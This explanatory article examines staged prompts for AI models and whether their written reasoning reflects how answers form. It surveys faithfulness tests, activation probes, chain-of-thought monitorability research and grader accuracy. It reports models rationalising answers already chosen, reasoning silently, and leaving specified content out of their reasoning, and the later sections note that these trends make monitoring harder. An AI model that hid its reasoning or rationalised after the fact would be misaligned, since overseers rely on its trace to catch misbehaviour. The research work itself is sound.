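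A prompt can change which first token is likely. But the model computes that token in one pass through the network, even if the prompt asks for a pause, and it has no earlier, unwritten reply to discard. To reconsider an idea over several steps, the model has to write something, either in a reasoning trace or in the reply. The protocol's example does this by writing out the four checks.

The evidence consists of informal observations from more than 500 working sessions and software that the author wrote with a model in a single session and that passes 124 tests. The author also reports the same effect on models from several companies. A generally good prompt could also work on all of those models, so this result doesn't rule out a placebo or the benefit of generally good prompting, as the author argues it does. In the main example, a user asks for one number to be changed and an unguided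 model rewrites 47 lines. The sentence "Change only this number" might have prevented that as well as the whole protocol did.

The second protocol, a prompt of about 1,100 tokens in pseudo-code, contains a "hard stop". The model is to work out the gap between what it needs and what it has:

Δ = Goal − (Context + Tools)

If Δ is too large, the model must ask exactly one question and give no answer yet. This is a self-judged gate because the model writes its own judgement that the gap is large or small, with no quantities to subtract despite the notation. Its author concedes that the method depends on the model being honest about what it doesn't know, that checks in code are more reliable, and that formal benchmarks are still to come.

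The published demonstration concerns a pay scheme for a sales team. A larger Gemini model without the protocol immediately outputs generic commission rates. A smaller one with the protocol first outputs questions about the length of the sales cycle and the profit margin, then a scheme suited to long projects. The smaller model also received extra information from the user, so the better result could have come from the model, the prompt or that information.

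In the demonstration, the model also applies the gate loosely. The "one question" is a request for two facts. The user's published reply gives the sales cycle and the contract size but not the margin, and the model describes the remaining gap as minor and goes ahead.

Neither protocol has been tested in a controlled comparison, which would run the same model on the same tasks many times with and without the prompt. Without that comparison, we can't tell how often the model would have behaved well anyway. Jo's perfect score for the STAR prompt on Sonnet 4.6 has the same weakness. A fair test would also include a short, plain instruction with the same aim, because a long protocol is only worth using if it works better than a short one.

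### Software gates, step by step

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the model to follow the order can move part of the procedure into a program that makes separate calls. The program first sends the commuter's question with only the Restate and Missing instructions, and stores the reply. It then sends the Work instruction with the stored reply, followed by the Ready instruction. If the model names a missing fact, the program asks the commuter for it and waits. Otherwise, it requests the answer.

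This guarantees the order of the requests, and if the program shows only the final reply, the commuter never sees an early verdict. The model can still write "which it isn't" under Restate, and the program will pass those words on to the later stages unless something removes them. The accuracy of the Ready judgement also still depends on the model.

When a program withholds tools, it leaves the tools for later stages off the list it gives the model, rejects any call to them, and adds them once a condition is met. This guarantees that the model can't use those tools too early, but it may still plan carelessly or reach the same result another way. Some of Shin's models still broke the procedure after losing the batch tool.

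Required fields work inside a single reply. If the software enforces both the fields and their order, every field will appear in order. The software doesn't control what the model writes in them, so "Nothing important" is a valid entry in the Missing field.

A program can also inspect a finished reply before the user sees it. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, built such a check for tutors and substituted a prepared reply for any that failed. On 599 replies from Gemini 3.5, a strict version reduced the replies flagged as leaks by a panel of models from 181 to 0, but it replaced 581 replies, and the panel rated the results less helpful. In a later test of another version on unseen problems, flagged leaks fell from 42 to 8 in 480 attempts to extract an answer. Kadir says the design guarantees that no reply goes out without passing the check,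 but the check may fail to recognise a leak.

*Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) reports that two small tutor models revealed answers in 67% and 75% of direct attempts, despite instructions not to. A program that searched each reply for the final answer cut both figures to zero. The search had no effect when the student asked for a worked solution to the same problem with different numbers, because the forbidden answer never appeared. Leaks by that route stayed at 58% and 100%. They fell to 8% and 18% when the program also kept a record of each student's problems and compared the structure of the solutions.

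Pisan's tutor, which serves two university programming courses, combines several of these methods. Ordinary code limits how much help each reply may give, on an eight-step scale from encouragement to a full solution. The code reads the student's progress record but not the student's message, so a student can't raise the limit by arguing. A second program strips out solution code, and a separate model checks risky replies.

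In the first run with scripted students, about 77% of replies stayed within the limit, after correction for a grading fault, but the checks required revisions to 43% of replies to honest requests for help. After several rounds of repairs, 100% of replies stayed within the limit and the checks required revisions to 0% of replies to honest requests. In one of the later failures, the reply stated the exact bug in words, which the code detector could not catch because the reply contained no code.

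Each run had only about two dozen turns, and 24 successes out of 24 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. Pisan also based the repairs on failures in the same scripts, so real students may well find new failures.

### Edits made during generation

*Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) describes a program that checks a reply against an expert's rules while the model is writing it, when a correction can still affect the rest of the reply. When the program detects a violation, it replaces the faulty passage, inserts required words or has the model rewrite that part. The model then continues from the corrected text. In the commuter's case, a rule could delete "which it isn't" from the Restate line so that the later stages would not build on that verdict.

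The test used pairs of invented medical cases of hearing loss, and the two cases in each pair called for different conclusions. The table shows how often the model's output followed the medical protocol.

| Method | Target condition | Contrasting condition |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.5% | 1.6% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 25.1% | 58.9% |
| Edits during generation | 83.5% | 77.9% |

Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia emphasise that the step-by-step prompt more than halved compliance on the target condition. But averaged over the two conditions, it raised compliance from 28% to 42%, so it mostly changed which cases the model got wrong. The edits raised the average to 81%, a large gain, but the test covered only one medical problem, with cases generated from templates and rules written for that problem.

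The method guarantees only what its rules can detect and insert. If the program adds a sentence stating that the model has considered another diagnosis, that sentence will appear even if the model hasn't, so the software may produce only nominal compliance. The developer also needs access to the text during generation, which many hosted models don't allow. Deleting a premature verdict doesn't stop the network from computing it again.

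## Whether the written stages are where the answer is formed

The commuter's model could write all five stages in order after its network had already determined that the answer would be "don't buy". Reasoning written after the answer is fixed is called post hoc. Researchers test for it by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer, by corrupting a step to see whether the answer changes, and by predicting the answer from the network's internal state before the model writes it.

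### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter model reason in writing before answering eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning averaged about four sentences. The researchers then kept only the first sentence, or the first two, and so on, and asked the model for its most likely answer. If the answer stays the same without the last three sentences, those sentences didn't determine it.

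To try this on the commuter's reply, a tester would cut it off after Restate and ask for a verdict at once, then do the same after Missing and after Work. The rail pass question is so easy that a current model would probably say "don't buy" every time. Suppose instead that the question involved railcards and peak fares, and that the working took four sentences. With none of them, the model gives its eventual answer in 40% of runs. As the tester restores the sentences one by one, this rises to 45%, 60%, 90% and 100%. Lanham and colleagues summarise such a curve by the area above it, which is the average shortfall from 100%. For these invented figures, the average shortfalls between neighbouring points give

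area = (0.575 + 0.475 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 4 ≈ 0.34

An area of zero would mean that cutting the reasoning never changed the answer. The table shows the areas for five of the eight sets, alongside the same measure for planted mistakes.

| Questions | Area, reasoning cut short | Area, mistake planted | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
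| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the school science questions. On LogiQA, unusually, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly raised accuracy, so a stage can evidently influence an answer without improving it.

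The test can also make reasoning look more necessary than it was. A model rarely has to answer partway through its reasoning, so the unfamiliar situation may itself make the answer worse.

### Planting a mistake

In their second test, Lanham and colleagues altered one step and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model had to find the share of all the people who have at least four. It originally multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 to get the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in one step, the model reached 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%, so the altered step affected the answer.

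An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The answer may not depend on the written reasoning, or the model may have corrected the mistake in the sentences that followed. Another model wrote the mistakes, and the researchers judged at least 80% of them plausible, so some of the altered steps may have contained no error.

On all eight sets, the area was larger for planted mistakes than for cuts. This makes sense, because cutting the working tests whether the model needs it, and a model that doesn't need the working may still be misled by a mistake in it. The commuter's model may not need a Work stage to see that day returns are cheaper, but if a tester changes £78 to £178 in that stage, the model may well recommend the pass.

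How a developer splits up the work also matters. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied both tests to several prompt formats. Planted mistakes changed the answer most often under factored decomposition, in which the model answers each sub-question separately before combining the results. A program that sends a separate request for each stage works similarly, so it may make later stages depend more on earlier ones, as well as fixing their order.

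### Reasons that fit an answer already chosen

Post-hoc rationalisation means giving plausible reasons for an answer that something else determined. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed this in GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and argued for it without mentioning the pattern. This and similar biases reduced accuracy by as much as 36%.

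In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for rationalisation without planting a bias. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. These low rates are encouraging, but the method detects only contradictions, so it would miss a model that always favours day returns and always finds reasons for them.

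### Reading the answer from activations

For every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from these numbers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple probe for yes-or-no questions. It reads the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning starts. To build it, researchers average the activations for questions that the model goes on to answer with yes, do the same for no, and subtract:

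w = average(yes) − average(no)

The score of a new question is the cosine of the angle between its activations and w, and a higher score points to yes. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. If the yes average is (3, 1) and the no average is (1, 3), then w = (2, −2). If the commuter's question produces (1, 2), its score is

(1 × 2 + 2 × (−2)) / (√5 × √8) ≈ −0.32

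The probe therefore predicts "no" before the model has written a word of Restate.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to find out how early the final answer can be predicted from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b as they reason. A probe on single tokens did little better than chance, so they used one that combines the activations from all the text so far. At each point in a trace, they compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when forced to answer there, and with the judgement of a second model that read only the text. They call reasoning performative when the probe can predict the final answer long before the second model can, because the text still reads as undecided at that point.

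On a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. A large difference means the text was mostly revealing an answer the network already had. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast between the two sets.

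One exam question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. As soon as the prompt ended, the probe predicted option B with over 90% confidence. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the trace turned to how Python 3 differs, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

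The probe was at least 90% confident throughout 215 of 522 exam traces. In the others, the reasoning could have had more effect on the answer. The gap between the probe and the reader may also overstate how much the written reasoning leaves out, because the reader could decline to name an answer until the text made one clear. A probe's early prediction doesn't prove that the answer was already settled, since the Python example shows that a strong early preference can change.

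Researchers can get stronger evidence by altering the activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this with a reasoning model's choice of whether to call a tool. A probe could predict the choice with high confidence, in some cases before the first token of the trace. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite choice, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The trace then often justified the new choice. An agent's written plan could likewise justify an action it was already likely to take, though such a wide range gives little idea of how often this happens.

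### Why some answers need written steps

A model can't settle every answer before it starts writing, because each pass through the network runs a fixed number of layers in sequence, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out. For example, a model might have to track a ball under one of five cups through a long list of swaps, where the effect of each swap depends on where the ball is by then. The network can combine some swaps in parallel, but most theorists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, it needs to work out only one swap at a time, because it can read the last position from the text.

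*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews the theory of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Essentially all known results place transformers that write no intermediate steps inside the complexity class TC⁰, the same class that limits a model forced to answer yes or no at once. Writing intermediate steps lets them go beyond this class. The usual proof shows that the model can simulate a computer by generating tokens that record the computer's state and memory contents after each operation.

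*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises two of the main results. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the length of the problem, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that written steps let a network with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as they get longer.

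So a model that reliably solves a long enough serial problem must have written something that helped it. An early experiment also suggests that the content of the writing matters. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots up to the same length, accuracy didn't improve, so the extra processing alone didn't help their model.

But the theory doesn't establish where in the output the necessary writing has to be. A reasoning model can do the serial work in its trace, and the stages in the reply may only be a report of the result. If a tester cut that reply short but left the trace in place, the five stages would look post hoc even though the model needed written reasoning to reach its answer.

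### How much current models can do without writing

The theorems don't say how hard a question must be before a particular model has to write. Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast*, estimated this from more than 30,000 questions in 43 benchmarks. They prevented the models from writing any reasoning and related each model's success to the time t that a person would need for the question. A curve of the kind they fitted can be written as

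P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the human time at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5, h was about three minutes. It has doubled roughly once a year since GPT-2 in 2019, though the data are compatible with anything from about every five and a half months to every 23.

A person could work out the commuter's fares in well under three minutes. In their blog post about *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff suggest that three minutes' worth of reasoning might also be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction. They stress that they measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning, not how often models do it. Some of the human times are estimates by Claude Opus 4.7.

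In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening. The technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some of them are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by 凤凰网科技 on the Chinese news site Ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. That is nearly three doublings in one step, although the figures aren't comparable with the three minutes for GPT-5.5, which came from different questions and different people.

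The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty doing this consistently over tens of thousands of words.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examines what makes models better at reasoning without writing it down and at controlling what their written reasoning contains. Lower perplexity after initial training, which means the model predicts text better, lets it do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through written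 reasoning to become harder as models improve.

The theoretical argument for written steps assumes a fixed number of layers, so changes in architecture could also weaken it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI has changed its architecture so that models can compute for longer before each token of reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that written reasoning can, with the same number of iterations. Such a model could follow the ball through many more swaps before it had to write anything.

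All this makes the visible order of stages weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer. The more a model can work out silently, the fewer questions it needs the stages for. Most models still follow format rules far less often in their traces than in their replies. If a new model puts every stage label in its trace, the improvement could come entirely from better control of the text, with no change in when the model settles on its answer.

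### When visible order is enough

A developer could object that only the order on the page matters, because the commuter never sees any activations. This is true for some products. A maths tutor may have the solution in its prompt from the start and only need to keep it out of its messages. A coding agent in planning mode may have chosen a particular edit before it writes the plan, but the user can still read the plan and reject it before any files change.

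Visible order is also enough when the reader can check the work. If the Work stage compares £78 with £120, the commuter can verify the sum regardless of when the network first computed it. Likewise, a proof can be valid even if the model settled on the conclusion before writing it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly measures whether a person can follow the written reasoning and whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer, and treats whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning as a separate question.

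The objection fails when the stages are meant to improve the answer, or when someone uses them as a record of why the model gave it. Suppose a clinic has a model list the risks of a drug before recommending it. If the model has already selected the drug, the list may omit the risk that should have ruled the drug out, and a doctor who checks every item on the list may not notice the omission.

Stages written in a reply call for particular caution as evidence of how the answer was formed. Korbak and colleagues note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that when a model without a reasoning trace reasons because a prompt tells it to, that text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. The same is presumably true of stages that a reasoning model writes for the user.

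A readiness gate that depends on a missing fact is different, because hidden computation cannot establish whether the commuter also travels at weekends. A guess may form before the model's question and persist after the reply. A tester can check for this without access to the activations by varying the reply. If the commuter reports no weekend trips in one run and ten a month in another, the recommendation should change from day returns to the pass.

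## How well graders detect skipped or reordered stages

A tester who varies the commuter's replies in this way soon has hundreds of transcripts. A grader has to decide whether each one contains every stage in order, with no early answer. The grader can be a short program, an LLM judge or a person.

A program that searches for markers, such as the label "Missing:", compares their positions exactly and gives the same result every time. But it doesn't check meaning, so it would pass the reply whose Restate line ends in "which it isn't" and accept "I weighed the costs carefully" as a Work stage. An LLM judge or a person can catch both faults by reading the stages' content, though the LLM judge may give a different result on a second run, and people are slow. All three grade only the text they receive, so none of them can detect a verdict the model reached in a hidden trace.

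### Decisions read from free text

Marker searches work badly when the marker is an ordinary phrase. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had three models play Texas Hold'em poker and measured how often a model's action contradicted its stated decision. The prompt told the model to reason step by step, write a line beginning "DECISION:", and then give its action in JSON. Wang extracted the stated decision with two programs. One searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call", and the other read the DECISION line.

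| Model | Contradictions, free text | Replies with a readable phrase | Contradictions, tag | Replies with a readable tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few to measure | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

Players who think through a hand mention several possible actions, and the first program often picked the wrong one. Wang concludes that most of the apparent inconsistency came from the measurement. A script that searched the commuter's early stages for "buy the pass" would make the same mistake with "You want to know whether to buy the pass", which only restates the question. A high rate of premature answers may therefore be partly due to grader error.

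The tag makes agreement easy, though, because the model writes its action right after the tag. In some of the free-text contradictions, the reasoning may really have favoured one action while the tag named another. Someone would have to read them to find out.

The last column matters more for stage order than it did for Wang. An instruction to write a decision line before the action sets two stages, and a reply without that line has skipped the first. DeepSeek's 1.4% excludes those replies. If they counted as failures, its compliance would be at most 62%.

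Wang did find real gaps one step earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. A second prompt asked for four labelled lines: the estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the chance of winning needed to break even on a call), a rule and the decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one reply, Haiku estimated a 0.42 chance of winning against pot odds of 0.167 and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, but Haiku called because its hand had "marginal strength".

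Haiku's choice differed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 decisions. Of the 653 errors that Wang could classify, 33.4% came from misapplied rules, 37.8% came from bad estimates, and the rest were close calls. Haiku was too cautious in 99.5% of the misapplied-rule errors. Misapplied rules caused only 8.4% of DeepSeek's errors. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its misapplied-rule errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

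A check of label order would pass all those replies. Wang's program caught the errors because the lines contained numbers it could compare. A program could check the commuter's Work and Answer stages similarly if the prompt required the two monthly totals on separate lines.

Graders can also disagree because they measure different things. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used three graders to judge whether reasoning traces acknowledged a planted hint that had changed the model's answer. Across 10,276 traces, a phrase search found acknowledgment in 74.4%, a phrase search backed by a panel of three models in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone in 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models with the panel and seventh with Sonnet.

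The largest disagreement was over hints that appealed to someone's opinion. The phrase search found an acknowledgement in 96.8% of these traces, and Sonnet found one in 53.9%. The search counted any mention, whereas Sonnet judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer. Similarly, a tester must choose whether to count a stage as done when its label appears or only when the work is there.

### Planted faults in written procedures

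The most direct evidence on reordered steps comes from *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers prepared 20 queries for each of 10 written procedures, for jobs such as patient intake and aircraft inspection, which gave 200 clean runs. They then made six copies of every run and planted one fault in each copy, for a total of 1,400 cases.

Four models judged whether runs were faulty. In one condition, they received the instructions, the query and the final output. In the other, they also received a trace of the run and, in the strongest version, a checklist of the expected steps. Their average accuracy was 49.5% without the trace and 57.0% with it.

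Singh and colleagues call these figures detection rates, but they include the clean runs, which the judges nearly always passed. The judges caught only 41.6% of the faults from the output and 50.6% with the trace. They raised false alarms on 2.6% and 4.9% of clean runs. The best judge, GPT-5.4 with the trace, raised no false alarms and missed 29.0% of the faults. (A judge that called every run faulty would have scored 86% on the headline measure, because six runs in seven were faulty.)

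The table shows how often each method labeled a run correctly. In the last column, GPT-5.4 only listed what had happened, and a program compared the list with the procedure.

| Planted fault | Output only, average | With trace, average | GPT-5.4 with trace | GPT-5.4 lists, program compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | 0% | 12.9% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Swapped steps | 0% | 1.8% | 7.0% | 91.5% |
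| Wrong branch | 76.7% | 84.8% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Extra action | 0% | 40.1% | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| Broken general rule, such as privacy | 61.1% | 51.9% | 98.5% | 91.0% |
| Wrong output format | 44.9% | 40.7% | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| None (clean run) | 97.4% | 95.1% | 100% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.4 was excellent at detecting four kinds of fault but very poor at detecting skipped and swapped steps, the two that matter most for stage order. It passed 150 of the 200 runs with a skipped step and 186 of the 200 with swapped steps. If a model swapped two stages in 30 runs out of 100, a judge that missed swaps at this rate would flag about two of them, and the tester would report 98% compliance instead of 70%.

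The zeros in the output-only column are less surprising, because a final output can look the same regardless of the order of the steps. The commuter's stages appear in the reply itself, so judging that reply is more like judging with the trace than judging from the output alone.

### Active steps and partial order

To grade a run, a judge has to work out which steps the query called for and which of them had to come first. Singh and colleagues write this down beforehand as a graph. Suppose a refund procedure has four steps:

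> A: confirm who the customer is
>
> B: check the purchase date
>
> C: check the item's condition
>
> D: approve the refund

An arrow in the graph means that one step must come before another, and the arrows here are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→D. No arrow connects B and C, so the agent can do either first. This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs of steps have a fixed order and others can go either way. ABCD and ACBD are both correct, and each of the other 22 arrangements breaks at least one arrow. A grader that accepted only the listed sequence would fail ACBD, although the refund is just as well supported.

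The same manual may also have steps for exchanges. Singh and colleagues leave these out of the graph for a customer who wants a refund, so the agent loses nothing by skipping them. The steps that remain are the active obligations. The program then computes three scores:

node recall = required steps found / required steps

edge conformance = arrows respected / all arrows

observed precision = actions that match a required step / all actions observed

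Reordered, skipped and unnecessary steps each produce a different pattern of scores. An agent that approves the refund before checking the item (ABDC) has a node recall of 4/4 and an edge conformance of 3/4. An agent that never checks the item (ABD) has a node recall of 3/4 and an edge conformance of 2/4, because both edges at C fail. An agent that does all four steps correctly and adds an unnecessary fifth has an observed precision of 4/5.

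The commuter prompt asks for its stages "in order", so strictly only one of the 120 arrangements of its five labels is correct. Six arrangements arguably satisfy the gate, since it only requires Restate, Missing and Work to come before Ready, and Ready to come before Answer. The prompt also branches, because Answer is not an active step when the reply rightly stops at Ready.

With these graphs, the program caught and correctly labelled all 1,200 faults and passed every clean run. This tested the formulas but not the program's ability to interpret text, because the researchers supplied both sets of graphs. They had checked the expected graphs by hand, and they derived the graphs of what happened from checked records and the faults they had planted.

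The last column of the table is a more realistic test because GPT-5.4 had to extract the steps from the text of the run. This method labeled 183 of the 200 swapped runs correctly, compared with 14 when GPT-5.4 gave an overall verdict. Giving GPT-5.4 the expected graph and asking for a verdict hardly helped, since it still passed 185 of the swapped runs. The improvement seems to come from having the model extract the steps and using code to compare them.

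This method raises more false alarms. They affected 12.5% of clean runs with GPT-5.4 and 39.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, but none with GPT-4o. Singh and colleagues attribute them mainly to actions that the model added to its list. But the program matches steps crudely, by the words they share, and it labelled all 25 of GPT-5.4's false alarms as skipped steps, so it may have failed to match steps that were there.

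The expected graphs were still hand-checked. When GPT-5.4 had to turn a whole procedure into a graph, it found 55% of the steps and 31% of the arrows. That is a serious obstacle for a long manual, but anyone can write out a five-stage graph in a few minutes. The benchmark also has no runs with several faults or with a fault that the agent later repairs, and real runs may contain either.

### Accuracy on ordinary instructions

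LLM judges also grade compliance with ordinary instructions more accurately when they check one constraint at a time. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions and 6,011 responses, with labels, mostly from human annotators, for whether each response met each constraint. GLM-4.6's ranking of the responses correlated at 0.42 with the correct ranking when the model marked the constraints separately, and at 0.27 when it compared whole responses.

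Their measure of how well a judge finds violations is F1. If P is the share of flagged violations that are real, and R is the share of real violations that the judge flags, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A new group of human annotators scored 0.744 on violations, Gemini 3 Pro 0.681, GPT-5.1 0.610 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.496. On constraints that the responses had met, the same four scored between 0.88 and 0.93. Those scores are not far above the 0.85 or so that a judge would get by passing everything, because the responses met 74.6% of all constraints. The human annotators scored well below 1 on violations, which suggests that whether a response broke a rule is often debatable.

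Results for instructions in a system prompt were similar, at 0.739 for people and 0.662 for Gemini 3 Pro. Judges found chained or branching constraints harder to assess, and a staged instruction with a gate has both features. Some judges also did not recognise that a system prompt takes priority over the user's message. Such a judge might penalise a model for giving all five stages to a commuter who had demanded a yes or no.

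Letting the judge reason improves its grading. GLM-4.6's correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.28 without its thinking mode, and a majority vote over five attempts raised it to 0.48. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may well be more accurate. But Wen and colleagues found that stronger models' responses were harder to grade, so the task will get harder as judges improve.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) also reports leniency in an LLM judge, which rated 176 texts as strongly related to their instructions when people rated them as only weakly related. For the instruction "Explain a belief", one text defined the word "belief" without explaining any particular belief. A judge like this might accept a Missing stage that explains why missing information matters but doesn't list any.

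### Conversations that leave the procedure

When a procedure runs over many turns, a tester may also want to know where it broke down. In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) built conversations in which that point is known. One copy of Gemma 4 31B played a service agent with a written workflow, and another played the customer. The researchers replayed each of 2,134 good conversations with the same random seed and gave the agent a hidden instruction at one of four points. The instruction was to switch to a different workflow, choose steps badly (for example, by skipping or repeating them), pursue a different goal, or meet a competing demand such as confirming every detail. The full set has 36,278 conversations.

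The graders had to name the first turn that left the workflow, or report that none did.

| Grader | Broken conversations flagged | Average distance from the true turn | Good conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five LLMs without the workflow | 72–83% | 4.5–6.5 turns | 10–30% |
| The same LLMs with the workflow | 93–97% | 1.8–2.6 turns | 17–82% |
| Simple statistical detectors | 93–95% | 1.9–2.2 turns | 12–16% |

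Judges need to know the procedure, but all five raised more false alarms once they had it, and gpt-oss-20b flagged 82% of the good conversations. The judges in ContractEval were too lenient, but these results show that a tester can't assume every LLM judge will be.

The statistical detectors sort turns into types, learn from good conversations which type usually follows which, and flag the first improbable sequence. They don't need a written workflow and can run during a conversation. However, they were trained on conversations from the same model and tasks as the test, and a developer with a new staged instruction has no such conversations to train them on.

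Burdisso and colleagues also had 30 volunteers judge 428 of the conversations with the workflow beside them as numbered steps. Before learning how the researchers had made the conversations, the volunteers gave the good ones an average of 94 out of 100 for following the steps. Conversations with the three kinds of hidden instruction that break the workflow itself averaged 14 when the instruction came at the first point and 58 when it came at the last. A late break leaves more correct steps before it, so it is easier to excuse or overlook.

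After the researchers told the volunteers which hidden instruction to look for, the volunteers confirmed that the agent had carried it out in 91% of broken conversations. In 8% of good conversations, they wrongly confirmed an instruction the agent had never received. When they correctly confirmed an instruction, they placed its start within one turn of the true point 77% of the time. When the researchers described the wrong fault in a broken conversation, the volunteers still confirmed it 45% of the time, so they were better at noticing that something was wrong than at identifying the fault.

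These volunteers did far better than Shin's, who recognised none of the compliant agent sessions. This is probably because these volunteers had the list of steps and every step was visible in the text.

Burdisso and colleagues also used the volunteers' answers to help choose an LLM judge from 13 candidates. They chose Qwen3.6-35B, which gave good conversations an average score of 97 out of 100 and rated a good conversation above a broken one 96% of the time. Yet in the earlier test, where it was given the workflow and had to name the first bad turn, the same model reported an error in 54% of good conversations. Asking for the first error probably makes a judge more likely to report one, though the two prompts may have differed in other ways.

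### What a summarised trace leaves out

Outside graders can't check the order of the reasoning trace for many closed models, because users see at most a summary of it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* and Google's *Gemini thinking* both describe these summaries, and Anthropic omits even the summary by default on its newer models.

A summary of a model's reasoning is a poor record of when the answer first appeared. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the summaries for Claude models are about a fifth as long as the hidden traces. In 9 of 18 hidden traces from Claude Opus 4.8 on competition maths, the model stated the answer before deriving it. The problems came from a 2025 contest, so the model may have remembered some of the answers. A summary that put the derivation first would describe the mathematics accurately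 but hide the early answer. A different model writes Anthropic's summaries, so a stage label in one could also come from that model rather than the hidden trace.

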